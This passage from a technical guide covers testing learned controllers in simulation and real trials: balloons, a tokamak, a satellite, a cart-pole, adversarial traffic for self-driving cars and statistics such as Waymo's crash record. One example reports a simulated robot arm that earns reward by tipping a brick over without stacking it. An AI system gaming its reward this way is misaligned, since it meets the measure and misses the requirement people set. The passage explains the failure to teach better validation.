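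Evidence elsewhere is limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a learned controller in a production data centre, but *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes such use at production scale as still in its early stages. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve. Talib adds that operators who can't see why a system acts as it does may restrict it to giving advice or switch it off.

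### A plasma in Lausanne

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), at the Swiss university EPFL, uses 19 coils to control the plasma's shape and position. Engineers normally do this with several feedback controllers, one for each quantity they want to hold steady, such as the plasma's position or current. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these controllers with a single neural network that turned magnetic measurements directly into voltages for all the coils, 10,000 times a second.

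This is the highest level of authority, and no operator could overrule a decision in time, so the team limited the risk in other ways. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a set moment, and an experiment on TCV lasts only a few seconds. During training, the simulator ended a run with a penalty if, for example, the coil currents left their permitted range. The team also used rewards and early endings to steer the policy away from conditions the simulator was known to represent badly. Such penalties discourage a policy from leaving the limits but can't prevent it, unlike the 59 fixed constraints in the buildings.

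The network held a range of plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Success in these experiments on a research machine doesn't establish that the controller was ready for routine use. In *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2023), Tracey and colleagues acknowledged that the method had significant drawbacks compared with conventional feedback. Their improved version raised shape accuracy by up to 65 per cent in simulation, and they also ran it on TCV. In October 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership that includes research on learned control with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a much larger machine called SPARC. A policy for SPARC would need its own limits, since losing a more energetic plasma can do far more damage.

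### Why the reward is not the requirement

A requirement describes what people need from the controller. Engineers choose the reward partly to make training work, and a policy can get a high reward without meeting the requirement.

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on another brick. One version of the reward function rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's underside, since stacking the brick would raise it. The arm learned to tip the brick over instead of stacking it, which also raised the underside. The training had worked as designed, and a graph of the reward alone would have shown progress.

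*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an even simpler example. It describes a set of simulated practice tasks, and in the easiest, the policy chooses how many chillers to run, with no constraint on temperature. The best policy is to run none. The designers intended this as a basic check on the learning algorithm, but running none would also be optimal at a real plant if the reward counted only energy use.

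Loon's reward was closer to its requirement. As *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets it out, a balloon at distance Δ from its station earned 1 at each step inside the radius ρ of 50 km, and outside it earned

c × 2^(−(Δ − ρ)/τ)

The constant c makes the reward drop sharply at the edge, and τ is the distance over which the remainder halves. Unlike time in range, this reward still rises as a distant balloon drifts closer. That makes it better for training, but it doesn't describe what customers need any better. The Naval Research Laboratory team tried this reward and two others on its own balloons, and could compare the policies because it measured them all by time in range.

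A requirement has to be specific enough for a policy to fail it. For a balloon controller in simulation, it might be written like this:

On 1,000 two-day flights between 10° south and 10° north, in winds that played no part in its design or training, the controller must

- keep the balloon in range at least 3 percentage points longer than the baseline does in the same winds, with the whole 95 per cent confidence interval above 3;
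- end no flight early through excess pressure;
- trigger the low-battery cut-off no more often than the baseline.

The second line is there because an average can hide a dangerous failure. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, a team from Cornell and the University of California San Diego tested MPPI, a planner that samples many possible plans and combines them, giving more weight to the better ones. It kept balloons in range 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 29.6 per cent for Loon's released network, but 92 of its 1,000 flights ended early because the balloon became over-pressurised. The two averages were about equal even though the team counted the rest of each of those flights as out of range.

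A poorly chosen measure can also hide a fault. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on the ordinary controller's records often ignored the proposed action and predicted from the state of the plant alone. Their prediction errors were low because the ordinary controller had rarely varied its actions. These networks would have met a requirement for accurate predictions on past data, but they were useless for control, which depends on predicting what a different action would do.

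### Choosing a baseline that could win

The baseline is the controller that the learned one has to beat. The obvious choice is the one already in use, since that comparison shows the owner whether switching is worthwhile, but it still has to be made carefully. In the two building trials, Luo and colleagues first had the existing rules tuned, then alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9 and 13 per cent less energy at the two sites. It would probably have saved more against untuned rules, which most buildings have, but the result would have been less informative.

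The baseline should include the best controller that engineers can build from an explicit model, using the same information as the learned controller. Without that comparison, a validator can't tell whether the job needs a policy that nobody can explain, even if the policy beats the current rules. Loon's published comparison was with StationSeeker, a hand-written rule. In November 2025, *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* supplied the comparison with a model-based controller, in simulation.

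The team used the Balloon Learning Environment, the public simulator that includes Loon's released network. Greaves and Castro explain that the simulator generates wind forecasts with a neural network trained on historical winds, then adds noise to produce the "real" winds the balloon flies in.

Model predictive control uses a model of the system to plan a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again from wherever the system has ended up. The planner works like this:

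1. It estimates the winds at each height by correcting the forecast with the errors that the balloon has measured so far.
2. It generates 100 random plans, each of which heads for some height and roughly stays there. To these it adds its previous plan and a plan to coast, and keeps whichever has the lowest predicted cost.
3. It calculates how a small change to each action in that plan would alter the cost, changes all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this up to 100 times.
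4. It carries out the first 72 minutes of the resulting 12-hour plan and starts again.

The cost at each step is the squared distance from the station in kilometres, plus a battery penalty of up to 2,500. A balloon 40 km away with a full battery has a cost of 1,600. At 10 per cent charge, the same balloon has a penalty of 1,250 and a total cost of 2,850. The planner will therefore keep a balloon somewhat farther from the station if doing so avoids draining the battery. An engineer can see this trade-off in the formula and change it without retraining anything.

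Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights in the same winds, the planner did better on every measure except computing time:

| | Planner | Loon's released network |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Low-battery violations per flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Score on the network's own reward | 513 | 426 |
| Computing time per three-minute step | 0.131 s | 0.0011 s |

The planner's time in range was 24 per cent higher than the network's, or about 1.8 extra hours a day. The confidence intervals are less than one percentage point either side, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The planner also scored higher on the reward the network was trained on, although it was optimising a different objective, so a badly chosen reward is unlikely to explain why the network did worse. The planner needed about 120 times as much computing, but a balloon's controller has minutes to do it.

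The team then varied one part of the planner at a time. The planner still beat the network when it used a single random starting plan, any of four wind models, or a crude balloon model that held temperature, volume and battery charge constant. It lost only when it looked just 90 minutes ahead or replanned as rarely as every 9.6 hours. It did worse looking 24 hours ahead than 12. Correcting the forecast with the balloon's own measurements helped most. With those corrections, the planner did better using a single column of winds above and below the balloon than using the full uncorrected forecast. The network received the same wind information as that column contained, so the planner's advantage didn't come from better data.

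The planner has never flown a real balloon, and all the tests were in the public simulator, near the equator, with winds based on 2011 to 2014. Loon's network had first trained in Loon's own simulator, on what *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* describes as a broader geographical region. It may have given up some performance in the public simulator to handle conditions that never occur there. The network improves with further training in the public simulator, and one published figure for that version is about 38 per cent. The planner's standard version leads this by only 1.4 percentage points. The team estimates that the planner's best version would lead by 5 to 10 per cent in relative terms, but it could not test this because the improved network isn't available.

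The planner also treats its wind estimates as certain, as Loon's earlier search programs did. When the team increased the gap between forecast and real winds, the planner's lead shrank and then disappeared at about three times the usual noise. The network caps the wind speeds it takes as input, which may have kept extreme winds from producing strange decisions. A validator who expects poor forecasts could reasonably prefer the network on this evidence, though the noise test used only 100 flights at each level.

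This doesn't show that Loon chose badly in 2019, given the planners it had. But its results showed only that the network beat StationSeeker, and readers could easily conclude from them that station-keeping needed a learned policy. The 2025 result removes the basis for that conclusion in the simulator, but whether real balloons need a learned policy is still an open question.

The cooling trials have the same gap. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that model predictive control has already worked on data-centre chiller plants, but Luo and colleagues compared their system only with rules. They avoided a planner because someone would have to build, check and maintain a detailed physical model of every building. Avoiding that work may well justify a learned controller, but a 13 per cent saving against a set of rules doesn't test whether it does.

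A slow planner is not a practical option for controlling a plasma. The balloon planner takes 0.131 seconds, which is about 1,300 of TCV's control steps. The explicit baseline is the set of feedback controllers that TCV already used, which run fast enough and which engineers know how to analyse. A learned policy is justified only if it can hold shapes that those controllers cannot, or if it saves enough design work to outweigh the extra effort of validating it.

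## Testing in simulation

Comparing the balloon planner with Loon's network took about 55 years of simulated flying for each controller, a trial nobody could run in the real sky. In simulation, a tester can also give two controllers the same wind, start a run one second before a likely collision, and let them crash as often as necessary. But the scores are only as reliable as the simulator, and a policy may score well partly because it has learned the simulator's quirks, as Loon's network may have done.

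A sound test in simulation has five parts:

1. Check the simulator against logs from the real system.
2. Test the policy in conditions that played no part in its training.
3. Vary physical quantities, such as mass, friction and delay, over the ranges they could really take.
4. Train the policy several times from different random starting points, and test every result.
5. Report the worst runs as well as the average.

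### Checking the simulator, then the policy

Engineers check a simulator's physics by replaying a log: they start the simulator in the state the real system was in, feed it the same commands and compare the two paths. If a simulated car brakes from 50 km/h in 12 metres and the real one took 15, any policy that brakes late will look safer in simulation than it is. A good match validates the simulator only for the situations in the log. A new policy may take the system into states that the old controller never reached, so engineers need to repeat the check with logs from the new policy's first real trials.

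Replay doesn't work well for traffic, because recorded drivers can't react when a car behaves differently from the one in the recording. Testers instead compare statistics from simulated and real traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, simulated human drivers at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. Their simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data, and its mix of crash types was similar to the mix in Ann Arbor's records.

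This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes scaling the simulated drivers' error rates to agree with crash data, so the match may mostly show that the scaling worked. The team also had no real measurements to compare with the simulated traffic's density, speeds and waiting times. The simulator may therefore produce the right number of crashes without accurately reproducing the ordinary driving that precedes them.

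Test conditions should differ from training conditions in the same ways that reality will. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses two sets of winds for this purpose. The policy receives a reconstructed weather record as its forecast, while the balloon drifts in winds built from weather-balloon measurements. Real winds can blow in the opposite direction to the forecast, and the winds at one height often change independently of those at another. Adding random noise to the forecast would have been easier, but a policy exposed only to mild, even noise would not encounter errors like these.

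Repeated training is necessary because a single good policy may be the result of luck. Each policy starts from random weights and learns from partly random experience, so running the same program twice gives two different policies. The same balloon team also found that its best policies were extremely sensitive to training settings, especially the size of each correction and the share of random actions.

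The team also has to retest whichever policy it picks. Suppose ten policies all keep a balloon in range exactly half the time, and a test measures each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The best of the ten will score about 53 per cent on average, and this advantage will disappear on a retest in new conditions.

To assess the worst cases, Liu and colleagues ran each test case three times. A single collision failed the case, and a single failed case failed the whole skill. Under this strict rule, Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of 14 skills. It failed the unprotected left turn even though it collided in under 3 per cent of those tests. It collided in 79 per cent of the tests with pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

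A strict rule is fair only if the test cases are fair too. Liu and colleagues took 11,701 examples of cars cutting in, all from recorded driving, and graded possible test cases by how hard the tested car would have to brake. They sampled the hard cases most densely but left out any that required harder braking than human drivers had shown.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers rarely know a system's physical constants exactly. In *domain randomisation*, they vary these constants, as Loon's team varied the wind, and train the policy on many slightly different versions of the system in the hope that the real one will resemble one of them. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used this method for InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite from the universities of Würzburg and Berlin. The policy turns the satellite to a commanded orientation by changing the speed of three internal wheels. Engineers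 can't retrieve and reset the satellite after a bad run, and spinning it too fast could strain its antennas and weaken its radio link.

The procedure works like this:

1. The engineers list the quantities they are unsure of. For InnoCube these included its moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) about each axis, the errors of its sensors and the effect of its stray magnetism.
2. They give each quantity a range, from measurements where possible. The Würzburg team put a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber, recorded its sensor noise at the temperatures expected in orbit, and enlarged the noise by a fifth. Its final estimates of inertia differed from the design values by at most 2.5 per cent, but it allowed for 15 per cent either way.
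3. At the start of each simulated manoeuvre, the training program draws a value for every quantity. One moment of inertia, estimated at 0.0428 kg m², could come out anywhere from 0.0364 to 0.0492. The program draws some of the sensor noise afresh at every step.
4. The policy acts without receiving these values, and the program scores the result and adjusts the weights.
5. The program repeats this with new draws. The last round of training for the satellite ran for a billion steps.

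In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R(π, ξ)]

where ξ is one draw of all the uncertain quantities, R is the total reward that follows, and E is the average over draws. Because the objective is an average, the policy can still do badly in a rare corner of the range, such as the highest inertia together with the noisiest gyroscope. A tester should run those corners separately. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real system, but they also force the policy to compromise, so it may perform worse on that system than a policy trained for it alone.

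Randomisation can't vary an effect that the simulator's equations leave out. This limit affected both the satellite and a much simpler laboratory pendulum, with different results.

### A satellite that coped and a pendulum that fell

On 30 October 2025, an early version of the policy turned the real satellite to its target and held it there. Djebko and colleagues believe this was the first time a learned controller had done so in orbit. They then retrained the policy with tighter limits on rotation and a larger allowance for stray magnetism, which was stronger than expected after launch. In December the new version performed 13 manoeuvres in two series. Each time, it brought the error below 1 degree on every axis and kept it there for at least 15 seconds.

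The satellite took longer to settle than the simulator predicted. In the series of seven manoeuvres, it took between 44 and 96 seconds, with an average of 66, while simulations of the same manoeuvres took between 14 and 38 seconds, with an average of 34. The controller would therefore have met a 40-second settling requirement in simulation but failed it in orbit. The difference in final accuracy was negligible.

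The team found faults in the wheels that its simulator did not include. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after switching on, or stick when turning slowly, and its measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The policy probably worked despite these faults because it used feedback. Every second it received the satellite's current and previous states and its own last command, so once a wheel responded, the policy could correct for the satellite's drift. Feedback would not have been enough if a fault had pushed the satellite away faster than the wheels could bring it back.

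These flights are good evidence that the policy transferred, but little evidence that the satellite needed a learned controller. The conventional controller already on board reached the 1-degree standard in only 5 of its 13 manoeuvres, but its designers had never tuned it for high performance, because the mission's most demanding task allowed an error of 17 degrees. The sub-degree accuracy is the satellite's own estimate, based only on gyroscopes, which drift, and was not checked against an outside reference.

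The problem is harder for legged robots because every footfall changes the forces abruptly. Engineers at ETH Zurich found the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, especially hard to describe with equations. In 2019 they recorded how the real motors responded to commands, trained a network to predict the response, and built this network into the simulator. Using policies trained in that simulator, the real robot could walk and recover from falls. With a later controller, also trained in simulation, ANYmal completed an hour-long hike in the Alps. The hike showed that a controller trained in simulation could work on rough ground, but one hike is little evidence of how often the robot would fall.

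A much simpler transfer failed. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained two networks to balance a pole on a motorised cart, one in a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and the other in a simplified textbook model. The simplified model left out friction-like damping and some of the rotating parts' energy, and treated the motion as linear. Both networks balanced the pole in simulation.

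On the real cart, the network from the simplified model failed in three of five runs. The pole fell within five seconds in one, and the cart ran off its track in two. In the remaining two runs the pole stayed up, but the cart shook constantly. The network from the detailed model stabilised the pole on the same equipment, even when someone tapped it up to about 14 degrees from upright.

When Xu and Tran ran the network trained in the simplified model inside the detailed model, the motion looked nearly the same, except that the cart moved slightly past its 20 cm limit. A broader test, from about 81,000 starting states, showed a larger difference. The same network succeeded 33 per cent of the time in the simplified model and 20 per cent in the detailed one. The network trained in the detailed model succeeded there 57 per cent of the time. The sampling concentrated on states near earlier successes,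 so these percentages are useful only for comparing the networks.

The likely cause was the missing damping on the cart. When Xu and Tran studied the equipment with no controller running, the neglected quantities seemed to matter little. The cart's damping ranked fifth of twelve quantities in its effect on the motion with the simplified-model network in control, and ninth with the other network. An engineer therefore can't decide what a simulator may leave out by studying the physical system alone, because what matters depends on the policy. Randomising the simplified model's existing constants would not have added the damping. However, Xu and Tran note that other researchers have succeeded with randomised crude models when the network could infer the real dynamics while running.

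### Searching for failures

Random test runs rarely produce failures, so testers search for them deliberately. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable disturbances that would make a policy fail. A second learning program controls the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or other drivers' moves. It earns a reward when the policy fails and a penalty for improbable disturbances.

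Suppose the penalty for each disturbance is the number of zeros in its odds. Two disturbances, each with odds of 1 in 100, have a total penalty of four points, while one with odds of 1 in 1,000 has a penalty of three. If either route causes a crash, the program learns to choose the single disturbance, which is ten times as likely as the pair. In 2018, Koren and colleagues described the use of this method on self-driving cars.

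A testing program may settle on one crude way to make a controller fail. In an early experiment, Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, found that their program had learned to create dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and stopped it in the road. The fog exposed a real weakness, but a program that keeps returning to it will not find the others. Even a thorough search leaves gaps. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reports covering 84 per cent of safety-critical scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving system, but the scenarios all came from types of crash already in a Chinese database.

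A list of failures doesn't say how often they would happen. For that a tester needs a rate, and a low rate takes a great many runs to measure. If a policy fails with probability p, then after n runs the relative error of the measured rate is roughly

1 / √(np)

For a failure chance of one in a million, a 10 per cent error requires about 100 failures and therefore 100 million runs.

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in simulation, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. The tester draws each run x from a chosen distribution q(x) instead of the natural distribution P(x), and weights each failure by P(x)/q(x). Suppose a drone crashes only when a strong gust and a sensor dropout occur in the same run. Each occurs independently in 1 run in 1,000, so the drone crashes on average once in a million runs.

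The tester raises both to 1 run in 10. The drone now crashes in 1 run in 100, and every crash has the same weight, (0.001/0.1)² = 0.0001. If 10,000 runs produce 103 crashes, the estimated natural rate is

103 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 1.03 × 10⁻⁶

The error is again about 10 per cent, with one ten-thousandth of the runs.

Now suppose the drone also crashes whenever ice forms on it, which happens once in a million runs, and the tester hasn't thought of ice. The true crash rate is then two in a million. Because the simulator still produces ice at its natural rate, a set of 10,000 runs has only a 1 per cent chance of including any. The other 99 per cent of the time, the tester reports a rate of about one in a million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. If ice appears, the resulting crash will typically have a weight of about 1.2 instead of 0.0001, and the estimate jumps to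 about 60 times the true rate. The estimates from many such tests would average out to the true rate, even though almost every one of them would be wrong.

If the simulator can't produce ice, more runs won't help. Feng, Sun and colleagues state in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that, to avoid this problem, q(x) must be above zero wherever natural conditions could lead to a crash. The ice example meets this requirement and still goes wrong in practice, so a tester should also try several quite different sampling distributions and investigate if their estimates disagree.

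### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Choosing q(x) by hand is easy for one drone and two hazards, but hard on a road, where every nearby driver can do something different ten times a second. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues trained a network to choose it. Most of their simulated drivers behave naturally throughout. At selected moments, the network raises the probability that one car makes a dangerous move, and the program uses the change in probability to weight any crash that follows.

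Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the closely related task of making the tested car crash as often as possible, because almost nothing that happens on a road affects whether there is a crash. The team deleted the harmless moments, which made up more than 99 per cent of the steps in the training data, and joined up the rest. The network could then learn from what remained.

On a simulated two-lane road, the tested car crashed about 1.6 times in every 10 million runs of 400 metres. Measuring this rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million runs with natural traffic but only 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic caused a crash in about 1 run in 300. If every crash had had the same weight, as in the drone example, about 9,400 runs would have been enough, roughly a tenth of the number needed with uneven weights.

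The team also drove a real car on two empty test tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. The tests took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. These speed-ups, of around 100,000 times, are the largest in the paper. They apply only to the simulated hazards, which were the movements of other vehicles on roads of different shapes and did not include weather.

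Later work from Michigan extended the method to a wider range of urban traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic and then makes rare dangerous events more frequent. Liu and colleagues used it to estimate that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They also found that it stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault that its developers then fixed. Autoware's estimated crash rate doesn't show how often commercial self-driving cars would crash.

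Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, so it hardly needed an accelerated test: 33,000 simulated miles of natural traffic would have produced about 100 crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce the same number. Importance sampling is most valuable for such a car, but the car's failures are also the hardest to find, so the test is more likely to miss a whole class of them.

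### When one opaque model tests another

In a *learned simulator*, trained models replace some of the equations or rules. The public balloon simulator uses a trained model to generate winds, and ANYmal's simulator used one for the motors. Driving simulators increasingly use learned models to simulate the other road users. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide a generative model of several road users. The paper also surveys systems that use large language models to write collision paths.

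Feng and colleagues call their approach "using AI to validate AI". One objection is that if nobody can explain either the policy or the model that tests it, a good score may only mean that both fail to account for the same situations. This is most likely when both learned from the same recordings. If the recordings contain no cyclists riding at night without lights, neither model will have learned about them.

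Importance sampling partly answers the objection. Testers don't need to understand the network that makes traffic dangerous, because they know the probability it gave each move and can correct for it exactly. With adequate coverage, a badly trained network only means that more runs are needed. But the weights also depend on P(x), the model of natural driving, which comes from data too. If that model makes sudden braking half as common as it really is, and sudden braking causes all the crashes, the estimated crash rate will be about half the true one, even with more runs or a better adversary.

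Feng and colleagues also showed how a poorly trained adversary can mislead a tester. In one version, the network learned only from traffic it controlled. Crashes rose steadily during training, which looked like success, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The team could detect the error by comparing the estimate with results from 234 million tests in natural simulated traffic. For a much safer car, that comparison would require far more tests, and a tester might have to rely on the adversary alone.

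The objection is weaker when the tester finds a failure. An engineer can replay the crash, check that every driver's move was physically possible and plausible, and perhaps reproduce it on a track, without understanding the model that found it. Liu and colleagues did not have to explain their traffic models for Autoware's developers to fix the roundabout fault. A low failure rate gives engineers no such event to inspect, so a validator should accept it only with separate evidence that the simulation matches the real world.

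## Testing on the real system and judging how much evidence is enough

Trials on the real system avoid a simulator's errors, but they are slow and expensive, so engineers run few of them and chance affects the results more. A robot may do better on Tuesday than on Monday because the light changed or someone put a cup nearer its hand.

### A fair comparison of two policies

In a fair trial, testers run the new policy and the baseline over the same period, as in the two building-cooling trials. They randomise the order of the runs. The person who sets up and scores each run doesn't know which policy is in control, since someone who hopes for a particular winner may set up its runs more carefully or count its near misses as successes. The team decides what counts as success before the first run. It reports an uncertainty interval around each success rate, because a rate of 80 per cent is much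 less certain after 5 runs than after 500.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, tests whether a robot learns a task better if its policy has already learned hundreds of others. The team trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on one task at a time, such as coring an apple or setting a breakfast tray. It compared each fine-tuned policy with one trained on that task alone.

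The team tested the policies on real robots in bundles. In each bundle, it ran every policy once, in random order, from the same starting arrangement of objects. Before each run, the evaluator moved the objects until they matched a picture of that arrangement laid over the live camera image. After the run, the evaluator answered fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of the nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 per cent of the runs they rechecked.

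The team ran each policy 50 times per task in each set of conditions. Over all tasks combined, the fine-tuned networks succeeded more often than the baselines. For single tasks in normal conditions, however, the difference was statistically significant for only two of three tasks that had been part of the networks' earlier training. When the team altered the conditions, it was significant for two of five.

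The success rates are a poor guide to how a robot would perform in someone's kitchen. The team deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for about 50 per cent success, because two policies that nearly always succeed are difficult to tell apart. It also tested only one trained copy of each policy, so its uncertainty intervals don't include variation between training runs. After the trials, it found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have affected the networks' performance.

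### Stopping a trial early

With an ordinary statistical test, it is a mistake to stop after 20 runs because one policy is far ahead, even though robot time is expensive. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the tester applies a test with a 5 per cent error rate after every 10 runs, up to 50, stopping at the first significant result. With five opportunities to find a false winner, the overall error rate rises to about 14 per cent.

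A sequential test keeps the total chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better to at most 5 per cent, however often the tester checks the results. One simple version works like a bet. The tester runs both policies from the same starting condition and ignores every pair of runs in which both succeed or both fail. The tester starts with 1 point and stakes half the current total on the new policy in each remaining pair, so a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the policies are equally good, each of these pairs is a fair coin toss, so the expected total stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every pair and declare the new policy better as soon as the total reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

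More refined tests need fewer runs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a test called STEP, which adjusts the number of trials to the results so far and is designed to stop nearly as early as the error guarantee permits. The Toyota team also used a sequential test for success and failure, with a limit of 50 runs. When it compared several policies on a task, it made each comparison stricter to keep the error for the whole task at 5 per cent. It made no such correction across tasks, so a reader looking for differences across its 16 simulated tasks could expect to find nearly one false difference even if all the policies were equally good.

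### What a small number of trials can show

A run of successes puts a limit on the failure rate. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Fifty trials without a failure therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 6 per cent.

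Comparing two policies takes more runs than many testers expect. If the old policy succeeds in 40 of 50 runs and the new one in 45, the new one looks 10 percentage points better. But the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends from about 4 points worse to 24 points better, so the experiment has not established that the new policy is better. Even if the true success rates are 80 and 90 per cent, an experiment with 50 runs per policy has less than a one in three chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 200 runs per policy.

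These calculations assume independent trials, but the flight hours in Loon's Pacific trial were not independent, and neither are miles driven on one road. Those miles share the same junctions, signs and traffic, so a car that passes one junction safely 1,000 times has been tested on only one layout.

A standard formula gives a rough correction. If n trials come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same group, the trials carry about as much information as

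n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 trips on each of five days, and ρ is 0.2 because each day has its own weather and crowds. The 100 trips are worth about 21 independent ones, and if none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14 per cent instead of 3. Making 200 trips a day on the same five days would raise the total to 1,000 trips but their value only to about 25. The tester needs more days.

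### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people most want to prevent, but human drivers cause them too rarely for a short trial to measure. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security researcher Schneier takes their paper as an argument that regulators will need measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

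The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reported a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, which makes the distance 272 million miles. NHTSA projects a rate of 0.99 for early 2026 in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), which raises the distance to 303 million miles. Koopman makes the same calculation in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* with a round figure of 100 million miles between fatal crashes and gets 300 million.

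If one death occurs during the test, the required distance at the 2025 rate rises to about 430 million miles, and if two occur, it rises to about 570 million. A fleet whose true death rate was half the human one would need about 1.8 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving that it was any better than average. Measuring a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent either way would take about 96 deaths, or 8.7 billion miles.

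Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the original argument. But the argument applies only to a record without deaths. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo cars were involved in two fatal crashes in about their first 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either.

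Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing those miles by the deaths gives Waymo a higher death rate than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles per death. His arithmetic is correct, but two crashes are compatible with any true rate between about 0.2 and 5.7 per 100 million miles. The human average is well inside that range, so the record doesn't show whether Waymo's cars kill more or less often than human drivers. Raifman agrees that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to settle this, and Koopman estimates that it would need around 2 billion miles. Waymo also accepts that it can't yet draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

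### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are far more common than deaths, and Waymo's cars have driven far enough to compare their record on these crashes with that of human drivers. The middle columns below give the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars and the number that Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The numbers include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

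| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

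The counts in the top three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says its cars avoided. The intervals are calculated from the counts as if the benchmark were exact, so they reflect chance but not error in the benchmark.

Some results are still too uncertain to use. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none in 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about 15 per cent of the time. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo also reports no statistically significant difference from the benchmark in head-on crashes (9 against 13) or secondary crashes (19 against 30).

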